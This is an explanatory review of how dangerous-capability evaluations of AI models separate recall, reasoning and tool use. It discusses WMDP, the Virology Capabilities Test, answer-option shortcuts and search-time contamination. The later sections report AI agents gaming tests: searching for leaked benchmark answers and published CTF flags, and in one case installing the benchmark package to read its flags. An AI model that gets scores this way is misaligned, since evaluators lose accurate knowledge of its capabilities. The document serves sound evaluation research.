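# Separating Recall from Reasoning When Measuring Dangerous Capability Uplift

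## What are recall, reasoning and tool use, and why tell them apart?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm, most often with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them too. The results inform release decisions. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

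Most evaluations produce a score that does not show where the model's answers came from. The model may have recalled a fact it memorised during training, reasoned from a document it was given, or used tools to search the web or run software. The difference matters because safeguards act on particular sources. For example, deleting a fact from a model's training data does not stop the model from finding it on a public web page.

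### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, in which the model predicts what comes next in a text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the errors smaller. After weeks or months of this, over billions or trillions of examples, the model can write fluent English and can also complete "The capital of France is". Any facts it can produce without another source are stored in the weights, but not as a list in which a developer could find and delete them.

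How well a model recalls a fact depends a good deal on how often its training text repeats it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could check this directly in *NanoKnow* because they used nanochat, a family of small models with public training text of about 97 million web documents. They sorted general-knowledge questions by the number of documents that contained the answer. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than fifty documents as when it appeared in one to five. The smallest models recalled almost nothing, however often the answer appeared. When the search of the training text found no answer, a mid-sized model was right about 1% of the time.

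Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The developer cannot take back the copies, so any knowledge in the weights at release remains available.

### Uplift, and why a model's score is something else

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone:

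uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the stated alternative

If 12% of people finish a task with ordinary web access, and 30% finish it with web access and a model, the uplift is 18 percentage points. A claim of uplift has to state what the model is being compared with. The same 30% would be an uplift of 30 points over people with no resources, if none of them succeeded, and might well be a negative uplift over people with an expert tutor.

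"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute uses the word for bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that until researchers specify the imagined attacker and that person's resources, they have no principled way to decide what counts as success.

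Researchers also have to choose how to calculate uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) favour dividing performance with the model by performance without it, because ratios allow comparison between tasks with different scoring. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a warning sign in itself. However, a ratio doesn't show the absolute size of an increase. A rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5.

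One trial shows how much measures of uplift can differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on problems that people can solve at a computer. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI models, a difference of some 12 points and a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's headline figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio (odds are successes divided by failures), so reading it as a multiple of accuracy overstates the gain.

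Measuring uplift requires trials with people, which are slow and expensive. A cheaper option is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring that researchers give to the model alone, but its score can overstate or understate uplift. On LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark, models working alone scored 0.605 in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, while novices who could consult models scored 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) also cautions that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps with physical laboratory work. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every study to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether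 the participants contributed anything or merely passed on its output.

### Three sources of help and two kinds of test

Recall means producing a fact or solution that the model stored in its weights during training. Reasoning over provided material means reaching an answer from documents or data given to the model. Tool use means using search, code or other software during a task. Real tasks mix the three. For example, a web search is tool use, the page it returns becomes provided material, and the idea for the query may have come from recall.

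In a closed-book test, the model gets a question but no reference material or search. In an open-book test, it also gets relevant documents or can search for them. The names come from school exams, and *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), an early study of closed-book question answering by language models, drew the comparison explicitly. An open-book test that supplies the right passage measures whether the model can read it, while one that requires search also measures whether the model can find it.

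Training can partly separate recall from reading. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained small models on anonymised text to suppress factual recall. On one closed-book test of simple facts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 3.9%. When given the relevant text, the suppressed models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.091 rather than 0.128. Good calibration is not the same as high accuracy, but it suggests that a model that can recall few facts can still use the text it is given.

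### A dishwasher, a manual and a diagnostic program

Suppose researchers recruit several hundred people who have never repaired anything and give each of them a dishwasher that stops halfway through its cycle and shows an error code. A repair counts as a success if the machine completes a cycle within two hours. Only some participants can consult a language model. Some are given the manufacturer's service manual, some a diagnostic program that reads the machine's sensors, and some both. Nobody has web access. If a participant has a model, the model also gets a copy of any manual the participant has and can run the program if there is one. All the numbers in this example are invented.

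| On the workbench | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Service manual | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Diagnostic program | 12% | 48% | 36 points |
| Manual and program | 55% | 85% | 30 points |

The model works closed-book here, with only the participant's description of the fault and what it recalls about dishwashers. The 30 points therefore come from recall and from inferences the model draws from what it recalls.

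When both groups have the manual on the bench, the 15 points are what the model adds for people who could have read the manual themselves. If the researchers had compared people who had the model and the manual with people who had neither, they would have reported 50 points, 35 of which come from the manual alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make the same point about search in *Deep Ignorance*: if a search tool can fetch harmful information for a model, people can use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

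The novice trial produced a result similar to the manual row. On one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key published paper, and the group with models did no better than the group without (0.534 against 0.582, a difference within the noise). The researchers suspect that providing the paper changed the task from finding literature to reading it. That explanation is reasonable, but the result is shaky because the models were not given the paper, some of them refused to help, and part of the participants' instructions was accidentally missing.

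Among participants who have the model, adding the manual raises success from 40% to 60%, and adding the program raises it from 40% to 48%. Part of the manual's 20-point gain comes from participants reading it themselves. To measure how much the model gains from reading the manual, researchers would give the model alone the same repair questions, first without the manual and then with it.

### Why the sources do not add up

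In the table, success with both the manual and the program is 85%, which is higher than the 68% expected from adding their separate gains of 20 and 8 points. The program reports a sensor reading and the manual gives the normal range, and neither is much use without the other. There is therefore no unique way to divide the total gain between them. If the researchers add the manual first, it adds 20 points and the program adds 25, but if they add the program first, it adds 8 and the manual adds 37.

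Sources can also overlap. The manual alone raises success by 35 points over the empty workbench, and the model alone raises it by 30. Together they raise it by 50 points rather than 65, because the model already recalls much of what the manual contains.

A reader also needs some knowledge to follow a document at all. For example, a hypothetical stripped model is trained on the same text as the original, minus everything about household appliances. People who use it with no other resources succeed 15% of the time, compared with 40% for the original. With the manual, they succeed 52% of the time, compared with 60%. The manual removes most of the loss, but 8 points remain because it has an instruction to test the pressure switch but no explanation of what a pressure switch is.

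Gu and colleagues measured an effect of this kind by giving their models a passage containing the answer. The models still did better when the answer had also appeared in the training text. One model with 2.2 billion parameters gave exactly matching answers to 72.1% of those questions, compared with 61.0% of the questions whose answers the researchers could not find in the training text. When a second AI model graded the answers for meaning, the gap narrowed to about 4 points. Prior knowledge may not explain all of that remaining gap, because questions whose answers appear all over the web may be easier.

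Recall is harder to tell apart from tool use when a model searches for an answer it already remembers. For example, the model might recall that this error code usually means a blocked filter, search for the code together with the words "blocked filter", and find a forum post that confirms this. The record would show a search followed by a correct answer, even though the search supplied nothing new. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) looked for this pattern on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Without tools, one model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the models could search, the key information in more than half of their queries had first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in anything they had retrieved.

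The researchers then left the search function running but removed every document that supported the right answer. Average success fell to 6.2%, well below the 26.1% that the same models achieved without search. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the remaining documents included misleading ones, which may have led the models to miss questions they would otherwise have got right.

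*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) encountered this problem in designing its study of search agents. A DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of the 3,869 test questions without retrieval, so if it had written the answers, the study could not have distinguished better searching from prior knowledge. The study used Qwen3-32B instead, which answered 18.58% without retrieval, and this reduced the problem but did not remove it. Some of the correct answers without retrieval may reflect contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, though wide general knowledge would produce them too.

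### What removing knowledge can and cannot reach

Removing knowledge from a model can only affect help that depended on that knowledge. In the dishwasher trial, replacing the original model with the stripped one cuts uplift from 30 points to 5 when the workbench is otherwise empty. With the manual on the workbench, uplift falls from 15 points to 7, and more than half of the participants still repair the machine.

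O'Brien and colleagues found the same split in models they had trained after data filtering, which means removing documents on chosen subjects before training begins. They had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions covered proxy knowledge, biology that is safer to publish and stands in for hazardous knowledge in a test. The researchers asked each question closed-book and open-book. The filtered models lacked the knowledge but did well when given a passage containing the answer. Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, raises the same question of what the model can do when someone supplies the missing text. When help comes through documents and tools, the relevant safeguard is access control, which limits who may use a model, dataset or tool, and for what. How much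 protection comes from removing knowledge therefore depends on whether the user can get the missing information elsewhere.

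## What does a closed-book test measure?

Much of the public evidence on what AI models know about hazardous subjects comes from question sets that software can grade. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Such question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

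A closed-book score can reflect more than recall, because a model can also find the right option by working it out, eliminating the others, or picking up on how the options are written.

### WMDP and its proxy questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and more than a dozen universities introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). The set cost over $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

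The WMDP questions are proxies because a public list of the most dangerous facts would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three bands, from general science to directly hazardous information, and wrote questions only for the middle band. Each question may cover a prerequisite for hazardous knowledge, something closely related to it, or one component of a larger capability. They then removed anything sensitive or subject to export controls. The design assumes that knowledge of the middle band correlates with knowledge of the most hazardous one, so a model that knows the first has probably picked up some of the second. That is plausible for models trained on ordinary web text, but less so for a model that someone has deliberately altered to do badly on WMDP, a problem that comes up again with unlearning.

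Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They add that a high score doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

The test's designers write that the questions in part of the biology set mostly cover what an unskilled person can readily find online. A model that answers all of those correctly has shown recall, but may offer little uplift over the internet alone. The test also measures more than recall, even though it is closed-book. Some cybersecurity questions require the model to reason about program code or interpret the contents of a file, which is closer to reasoning over provided material.

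The model scores in the 2024 paper are now out of date. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP largely saturated, meaning the best models scored so near the top that the test barely separated them. It remains useful for weaker models and for experiments that try to remove knowledge, where low scores are the ones of interest.

Low scores need some care, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, then:

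score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 50% therefore corresponds to knowing a third of the answers. The formula assumes that guesses are random, which may not be true on WMDP.

### Answering without the question

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. Under the formula, a test-taker who did this would appear to know 28% of the subject. The strategy likely works because right answers need qualifications that wrong answers don't, which makes them longer.

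To measure how much such cues help, the researchers showed three models the four answer options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Memorization is unlikely to explain the highest score, because Llama 3.3's reported training data ends in December 2023, about three months before WMDP came out.

All three models were right on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the set. If each had guessed independently at its own success rate, all three would have been right on about 180, so they were probably responding to the same features of the options. The first fix was to drop the 405 questions, leaving 868. By subtraction, the three models were right on 27% to 34% of those 868, which is close to chance.

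This repair may remove some real knowledge along with the cues. The options are often complete statements about biology, and if only one of the four is true, a model that knows the subject can pick it out without seeing the question. A test given without the question cannot distinguish that model from one that tends to choose longer options.

The second repair keeps the question but presents each answer option separately. The researchers put each option after the question, calculated the probability the model assigned to that option's text, adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as the model's choice. They excluded 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The remaining 1,076 include some of the 405 that the first repair dropped.

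O'Brien and colleagues tested two of their own models on these versions, one trained on ordinary data and one trained after strict filtering of biology documents. Random guessing would score 25% in every row.

| Version of the WMDP biology set | Ordinary model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| The 868 remaining questions | 43.2% | 34.7% |
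| 1,076 questions, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |

On the full set, the filtered model keeps a bit more than half of the ordinary model's margin over chance. Dropping the guessable questions lowers both scores but leaves that proportion almost unchanged. The filtered model falls to chance only when it cannot compare the options. Depending on the format, then, one could conclude that filtering removed about half of the knowledge or all of it. It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth, because the multiple-choice versions may still contain undiscovered cues, and scoring each answer by its probability may miss knowledge that the model would have put in other words.

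The filtered model may also have scored lower because filtering removed examples of biology tests, leaving it less familiar with exams. To check, the researchers gave an ordinary model and a more lightly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions and the gap between them stayed the same, so a lack of practice with the format does not explain the gap.

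### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP resembles a science exam, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, covers what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image.

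Virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, although they had internet access and answered only questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The test's format helps explain why experts score only 22%. SecureBio's recommended version requires test-takers to select every correct statement in a list and gives no partial credit. Suppose a list has five statements and a person judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. That person would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). On the same assumptions, a score of 43.8% corresponds to judging about 85% of the statements correctly. Blind guessing would succeed once in 32 attempts. The strict format makes guessing much less useful than on WMDP, but it also means that a score can double without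 knowledge doubling.

Scores have kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for that later OpenAI model. The model scored about the same on VCT-v2, an updated version that SecureBio describes as more resistant to shortcuts. This suggests that shortcuts contributed little to its original score, unless the update also made some questions easier, which could have offset the effect of limiting shortcuts.

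SecureBio has three other knowledge tests. Its *2025 in Review* lists them all as non-public, which makes it less likely that models have trained on them. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) applies the same approach to a few pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists possess. The model writes its own answers, so it gets no cues from answer options, and SecureBio grades each answer against a list of things it must and must not contain.

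GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on WCB. GPT-6.2 Astra scored modestly higher on HPCT but lower on the other two, and SecureBio concluded that the model's biological capabilities had changed unevenly rather than jumped.

Refusals complicate these comparisons. SecureBio often reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out the questions a model declined to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on HPCT by this measure, but it refused more than 90% of the test. If models tend to refuse the more hazardous questions, the few it answered are not a fair sample. The correction makes sense for estimating what a model knows, but it does not show how much help an ordinary user would get. This is especially true for GPT-6.2 Astra, which SecureBio tested with its developer's biological filters switched off.

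### Rare facts, inference or both?

Suppose a closed-book question describes a dishwasher that fills with water and then empties before the wash begins. One model recalls a forum thread about a drain hose fitted too low. Another had no example of the problem in its training data, but infers from how siphons work that the water is running out through the hose. Both choose the same option and get the same mark. Deleting the thread from the training data would affect only the first model.

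VCT questions could work either way, but SecureBio favours an explanation based largely on stored knowledge. Each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains much of that consensus, scattered across papers, online forums and patents, while an individual virologist has seen only part of it. On this view, much of what specialists regard as tacit knowledge has been written down, in pieces too small and dispersed for a search to find. The screening with non-experts showed only that those people could not find the answers, which may still have been in the training data.

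The timing fits this account. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, was released in February 2024, months before companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Beating the median virologist therefore did not require extended reasoning.

Reasoning may have contributed to later models' higher scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, about ten points below o3, which reasons at length. But o3 also differs from earlier models in other ways, including its training data, so reasoning may not account for the whole gain. The images are another reason to doubt that the test measures only recall. A model may remember what a failed experiment usually looks like, but it still has to recognise the failure in a picture it has not seen before.

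Most closed-book questions probably require both recall and reasoning. An inference needs premises, and the model has to recall any that the question does not supply. Researchers could learn more by adding an open-book version of each question. They could also search the training text for the answer, as Gu and colleagues did for nanochat, but the developers of the leading models do not publish their training text.

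The test is also limited by the accuracy of its answer key. A VCT score measures how often a model agrees with a small panel of experts, so as models improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" may be the panel's mistakes. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

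### Chemistry

There is less public evidence on chemical weapons, and most of it comes from closed-book tests. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions are proxies that test knowledge close to the sensitive material. ChemBench is a public question set on general chemistry, so a high score is evidence of chemical competence but only indirect evidence of knowledge relevant to weapons. SOSBench consists of hazardous requests in chemistry and other sciences and measures whether models comply, so a model can do well by refusing, however much it knows.

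The most detailed recent figures come from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, who gave twelve commercial models 3,773 four-option questions, 1,835 of them on chemistry. They took the questions from two existing scientific benchmarks and a Chinese college entrance exam. Besides the percentage correct, they estimated each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the ability of the person tested and the difficulty of the question on one scale:

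chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The 0.25 allows for guessing. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 62.5%, and it approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. The method usefully provides a standard error for every estimate, but it does not correct for shortcuts. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from how often the same twelve models got it right, so a question that models can guess from the wording counts as easy.

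In chemistry, scores ranged from 44.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, to 79.5% for GPT-5.5. Under the earlier formula, these scores would correspond to knowing 25% and 73% of the answers. They are weaker evidence about chemical weapons than they look, because only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern a specific hazard, 265 of them in chemistry. The rest cover background science.

Jin and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the 304 hazard-specific questions separately. The models' ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.93), but accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average. On the 138 questions closest to practical misuse, the drop was larger for some models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 82.2% on the full set to 67.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 79.6% to 78.3%. General science scores therefore predict fairly well which models know more about hazards, but are a poor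 guide to how much each one knows. The ranking result holds mainly for chemistry, because only 39 of the hazard-specific questions are about biology.

Jin and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model could recall in open conversation, because choosing from four options is easier than producing an answer unaided. But they count an empty reply as a wrong answer, which can lower a score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% in biology, below the 84.7% of the older Claude Opus 4.5, and those percentages don't show whether the newer model knew less or returned fewer answers. SecureBio, by contrast, leaves refusals out of its scores. Jin and colleagues also did not test whether the models had seen the questions in training, which is a real possibility with public exams and benchmarks.

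### From a score to a risk

Ho and Berg make the same argument about biological tests in general that Li and colleagues made about WMDP. A poor score is reassuring, because a model without the basic knowledge can't offer much help, but real tasks are messier than test questions, so a good score doesn't settle whether the model could help with them. They consider VCT much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz, and they treat VCT results as some evidence that models could help amateurs. But they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from any test of this type.

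Ho and Berg's criticism of ProtocolQA, part of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, shows why it matters what an attacker could do without the model. ProtocolQA tests whether models can spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol, so a model that is very good at the task may still not help the attacker.

They also note that question sets do not test manual skill or access to a laboratory, and sceptics regard the lack of either as a serious obstacle. They found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but no good grounds for ruling it out either, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

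Other papers have also raised concerns about validity. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions to replace assessments that lack a sound theoretical basis. Turner's review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), focuses mainly on the gap between benchmark scores and real-world risk. Uneven reporting is another problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each gave useful details about its tests that the other two left out.

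Some readings of VCT claim much more than its format can support. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* presents the results as a sign that AI risks turning amateurs into capable attackers. SecureBio itself is more cautious, stating that VCT does not measure how hazardous a model is because it covers standard methods that researchers use every day. In its view, the test shows that models can give the kind of advice that normally takes years of training to acquire, and that this applies to harmful work as much as to beneficial work.

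SecureBio also answers the objection that only an expert could ask such detailed questions. It partly agrees, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner to the point where an experiment fails, and that VCT covers the problems virologists expect people to fail at without experienced guidance. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, adds that SecureBio's team has validated AI-written protocols in real laboratories.

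That last piece of evidence answers the objection that good test scores show nothing beyond test performance, but trials with people are still needed to find out whether a beginner could carry out the protocols. The reply about beginners is harder to assess. In a VCT question, an expert has already noticed what went wrong, chosen the relevant details and often supplied the right photograph. A beginner would have to do all of that before the model's knowledge became useful, and a closed-book score doesn't measure how often beginners manage it.

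## Do models solve test tasks or already know the answers?

A test score is supposed to predict how well a model will do on tasks it has not seen, but the prediction fails if the model has already seen the test. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers end up on web pages, which then appear in training text and search results.

Contamination, or test material in the training data, lets a model produce the right answer from memory, even when the question was meant to take an hour of reasoning, and a grader who sees only the answer can't tell the difference. In search-time contamination, the model finds the test's own questions or answers online during the test. This looks like good research, because the record shows a query, a relevant page and a correct conclusion. (Shortcuts in the wording of multiple-choice options are a separate problem, since they work even on questions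 that nobody has published.)

Remembering a test answer is also different from remembering something useful. If a model recalls a hazardous fact, it can pass that fact on to an attacker, so a safety test should count that recall. But remembering that the answer to question 14 is C doesn't help anyone outside the test.

### Answers that turn up in a search

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often search agents, which are models that plan and run their own web searches, retrieve copies of the benchmarks they are being tested on. They gave three Perplexity agents the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They then checked every page the agents retrieved for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents retrieved a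 copy for about 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents were more accurate on questions they had found a copy of, one by more than 10 points and the other by 20. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the agents had been using the published answers. The GPQA results were less clear. Finding a copy brought no visible gain overall, probably because the agents could answer most of the questions without searching.

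A drop of that size on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by at most about half a point. But the researchers looked only for Hugging Face addresses, and answers can also appear in papers, blogs and forums. When they limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. Some of the help had therefore come from later pages, which may have contained legitimate information as well as leaked answers.

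Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks more widely, testing agents that run long series of searches before answering on six medical benchmarks. They mostly used Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, because its full search record is visible. They separated three kinds of leak: a link that points to the benchmark, a page that contains the question but not the answer, and a page that contains both. An AI model judged whether each page gave the answer away. On one benchmark where people had also labelled the cases, it caught 83% of the real leaks and raised no false alarms.

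Tongyi found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions that many websites have copied. On the newer MedXpertQA, it found about 1%. On MedMCQA, Tongyi's accuracy rose from 19% at the step where it came across an answer to 79% at the next step. This jump is somewhat exaggerated, because steps where Tongyi had not yet proposed an answer were counted as wrong. Pages that contained only the question did not reliably help.

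The paper's main finding is that search-time contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That looks too high, because the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the questions, which could add two points at most. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no benchmark-related link came up (20.8%), but those questions may just have been harder.

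A high leakage rate does not always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. But the 97% doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answers, because the questions had been online for years and may well have been in its training data. Turning off search doesn't remove that kind of contamination.

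### Old challenges and live contests

The most direct evidence comes from cybersecurity, where tests usually record every command the model runs. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which come from contests for human hackers. The organisers hide a secret string of text, called the flag, in a program, file or website. Contestants get the flag by finding a weakness, breaking a cipher or taking the program apart, then submit it as proof. Grading is easy because it only requires checking whether the submitted text matches the flag.

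After a contest, participants often publish write-ups of their solutions, sometimes with the flag included. Researchers then collect the old challenges into benchmarks. A model that submits the right flag may have carried out the attack, remembered a write-up or found one online, and it gets the same score in each case. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI systems that attack computers to find weaknesses, and concluded that pass/fail scores can't separate real ability from a good fit with a particular benchmark.

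One way to check is to compare AI agents' success on old and new challenges. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public set drawn from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and in five live contests in 2025, whose challenges had not been published before. It tested three models, each with two agent programs, and allowed up to three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old set and 6.3% in the live contests. All six combinations of model and program did better on the old challenges.

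Contamination would produce this gap, but so would a difference in difficulty. Lee and colleagues compared the contests using ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks them, and found the two groups broadly comparable. Those ratings apply to whole contests, though, so they are little help in comparing individual challenges. The researchers also could not inspect the models' training data. They describe their result as indicative rather than definitive, which seems right.

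Another limitation is that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash are far behind the models of late 2026. They also solved so few live challenges that a handful more would have changed the results substantially. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much contamination inflates scores today. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old benchmark still gave a usable comparison between them, even if it overstated the ability of all three.

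Lee and colleagues also tried to suppress recall by telling two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge and to rely on their own reasoning. The models solved 35 of 360 challenges instead of 49, or 9.7% instead of 13.6%. The paper treats this as a sign that much of the original success came from remembered solutions. The evidence is weak because nobody knows whether a model can ignore what it remembers when told to, the instruction may have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge, and the difference of 14 solves could be partly luck.

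### Copying from the web

The evidence on search is firmer because the logs show the copying. When Lee and colleagues gave one of the agent programs a web search tool, its success rate on the old set rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs they found 71 attempts to use a published solution, 63 seeking the flag itself and eight seeking a write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags, and read the answer from it.

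Only part of the 11-point gain came from copying. Human contestants also search the web, usually to read about a type of weakness or a technique, and nobody considers that cheating. On one challenge, the agent read general tutorials and then worked out how to attack the program it had been given. The paper shows that search-time contamination occurred often, but not how much it raised the score, because it does not divide the gain between copying and legitimate research.

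Copying from the web is easy to confuse with memorisation. *CTFusion* lists the 71 cases in its summary as "memorization events", although the agents had copied from the web. The two problems need different solutions, because cutting off web access would have stopped the copying but not the recall of memorised answers.

### Where the flags came from

A more detailed method is to examine how the agent got its flag in each attempt. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a system called CTF-ABACUS to do this. For each flag, it finds where the flag first appeared in the execution trace (the record of what the agent did and what the computer returned) and checks whether the agent had attacked the target before then.

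The researchers ran six much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, making 1,435 attempts in total. Two AI models from different companies separately labelled the steps in these attempts, in case either favoured models from its own family. Security researchers rechecked 92 results without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a model had carried out a real attack and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had obtained a flag without one.

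The agents recovered 1,056 flags, succeeding in about three quarters of the usable attempts. The table shows how they obtained the flags. The counts of 770 and 8 were calculated from the paper's percentages and totals.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target, then saw the flag | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Saw it in the test environment without an attack | 151 | 14.3% |
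| Recalled it from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked it up elsewhere | 8 | 0.8% |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags backed by a visible attack ranged from 62% to 87% across benchmarks. It was lowest on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges that AI companies have often used to test their models.

A model that produces a flag without a visible attack has not necessarily memorised it. In 127 cases, the flag appeared in the model's reasoning before anything on the computer had displayed it. Human reviewers examined all 127 and judged that the model had derived the flag in 115, for example because it had enough information to do the calculation itself rather than write a program for it. They judged that it had recalled the flag in nine, so counting all 127 as memorised would have overstated recall by a factor of 14. The remaining three were a guess, a leak from elsewhere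 in the run and a case the reviewers could not settle.

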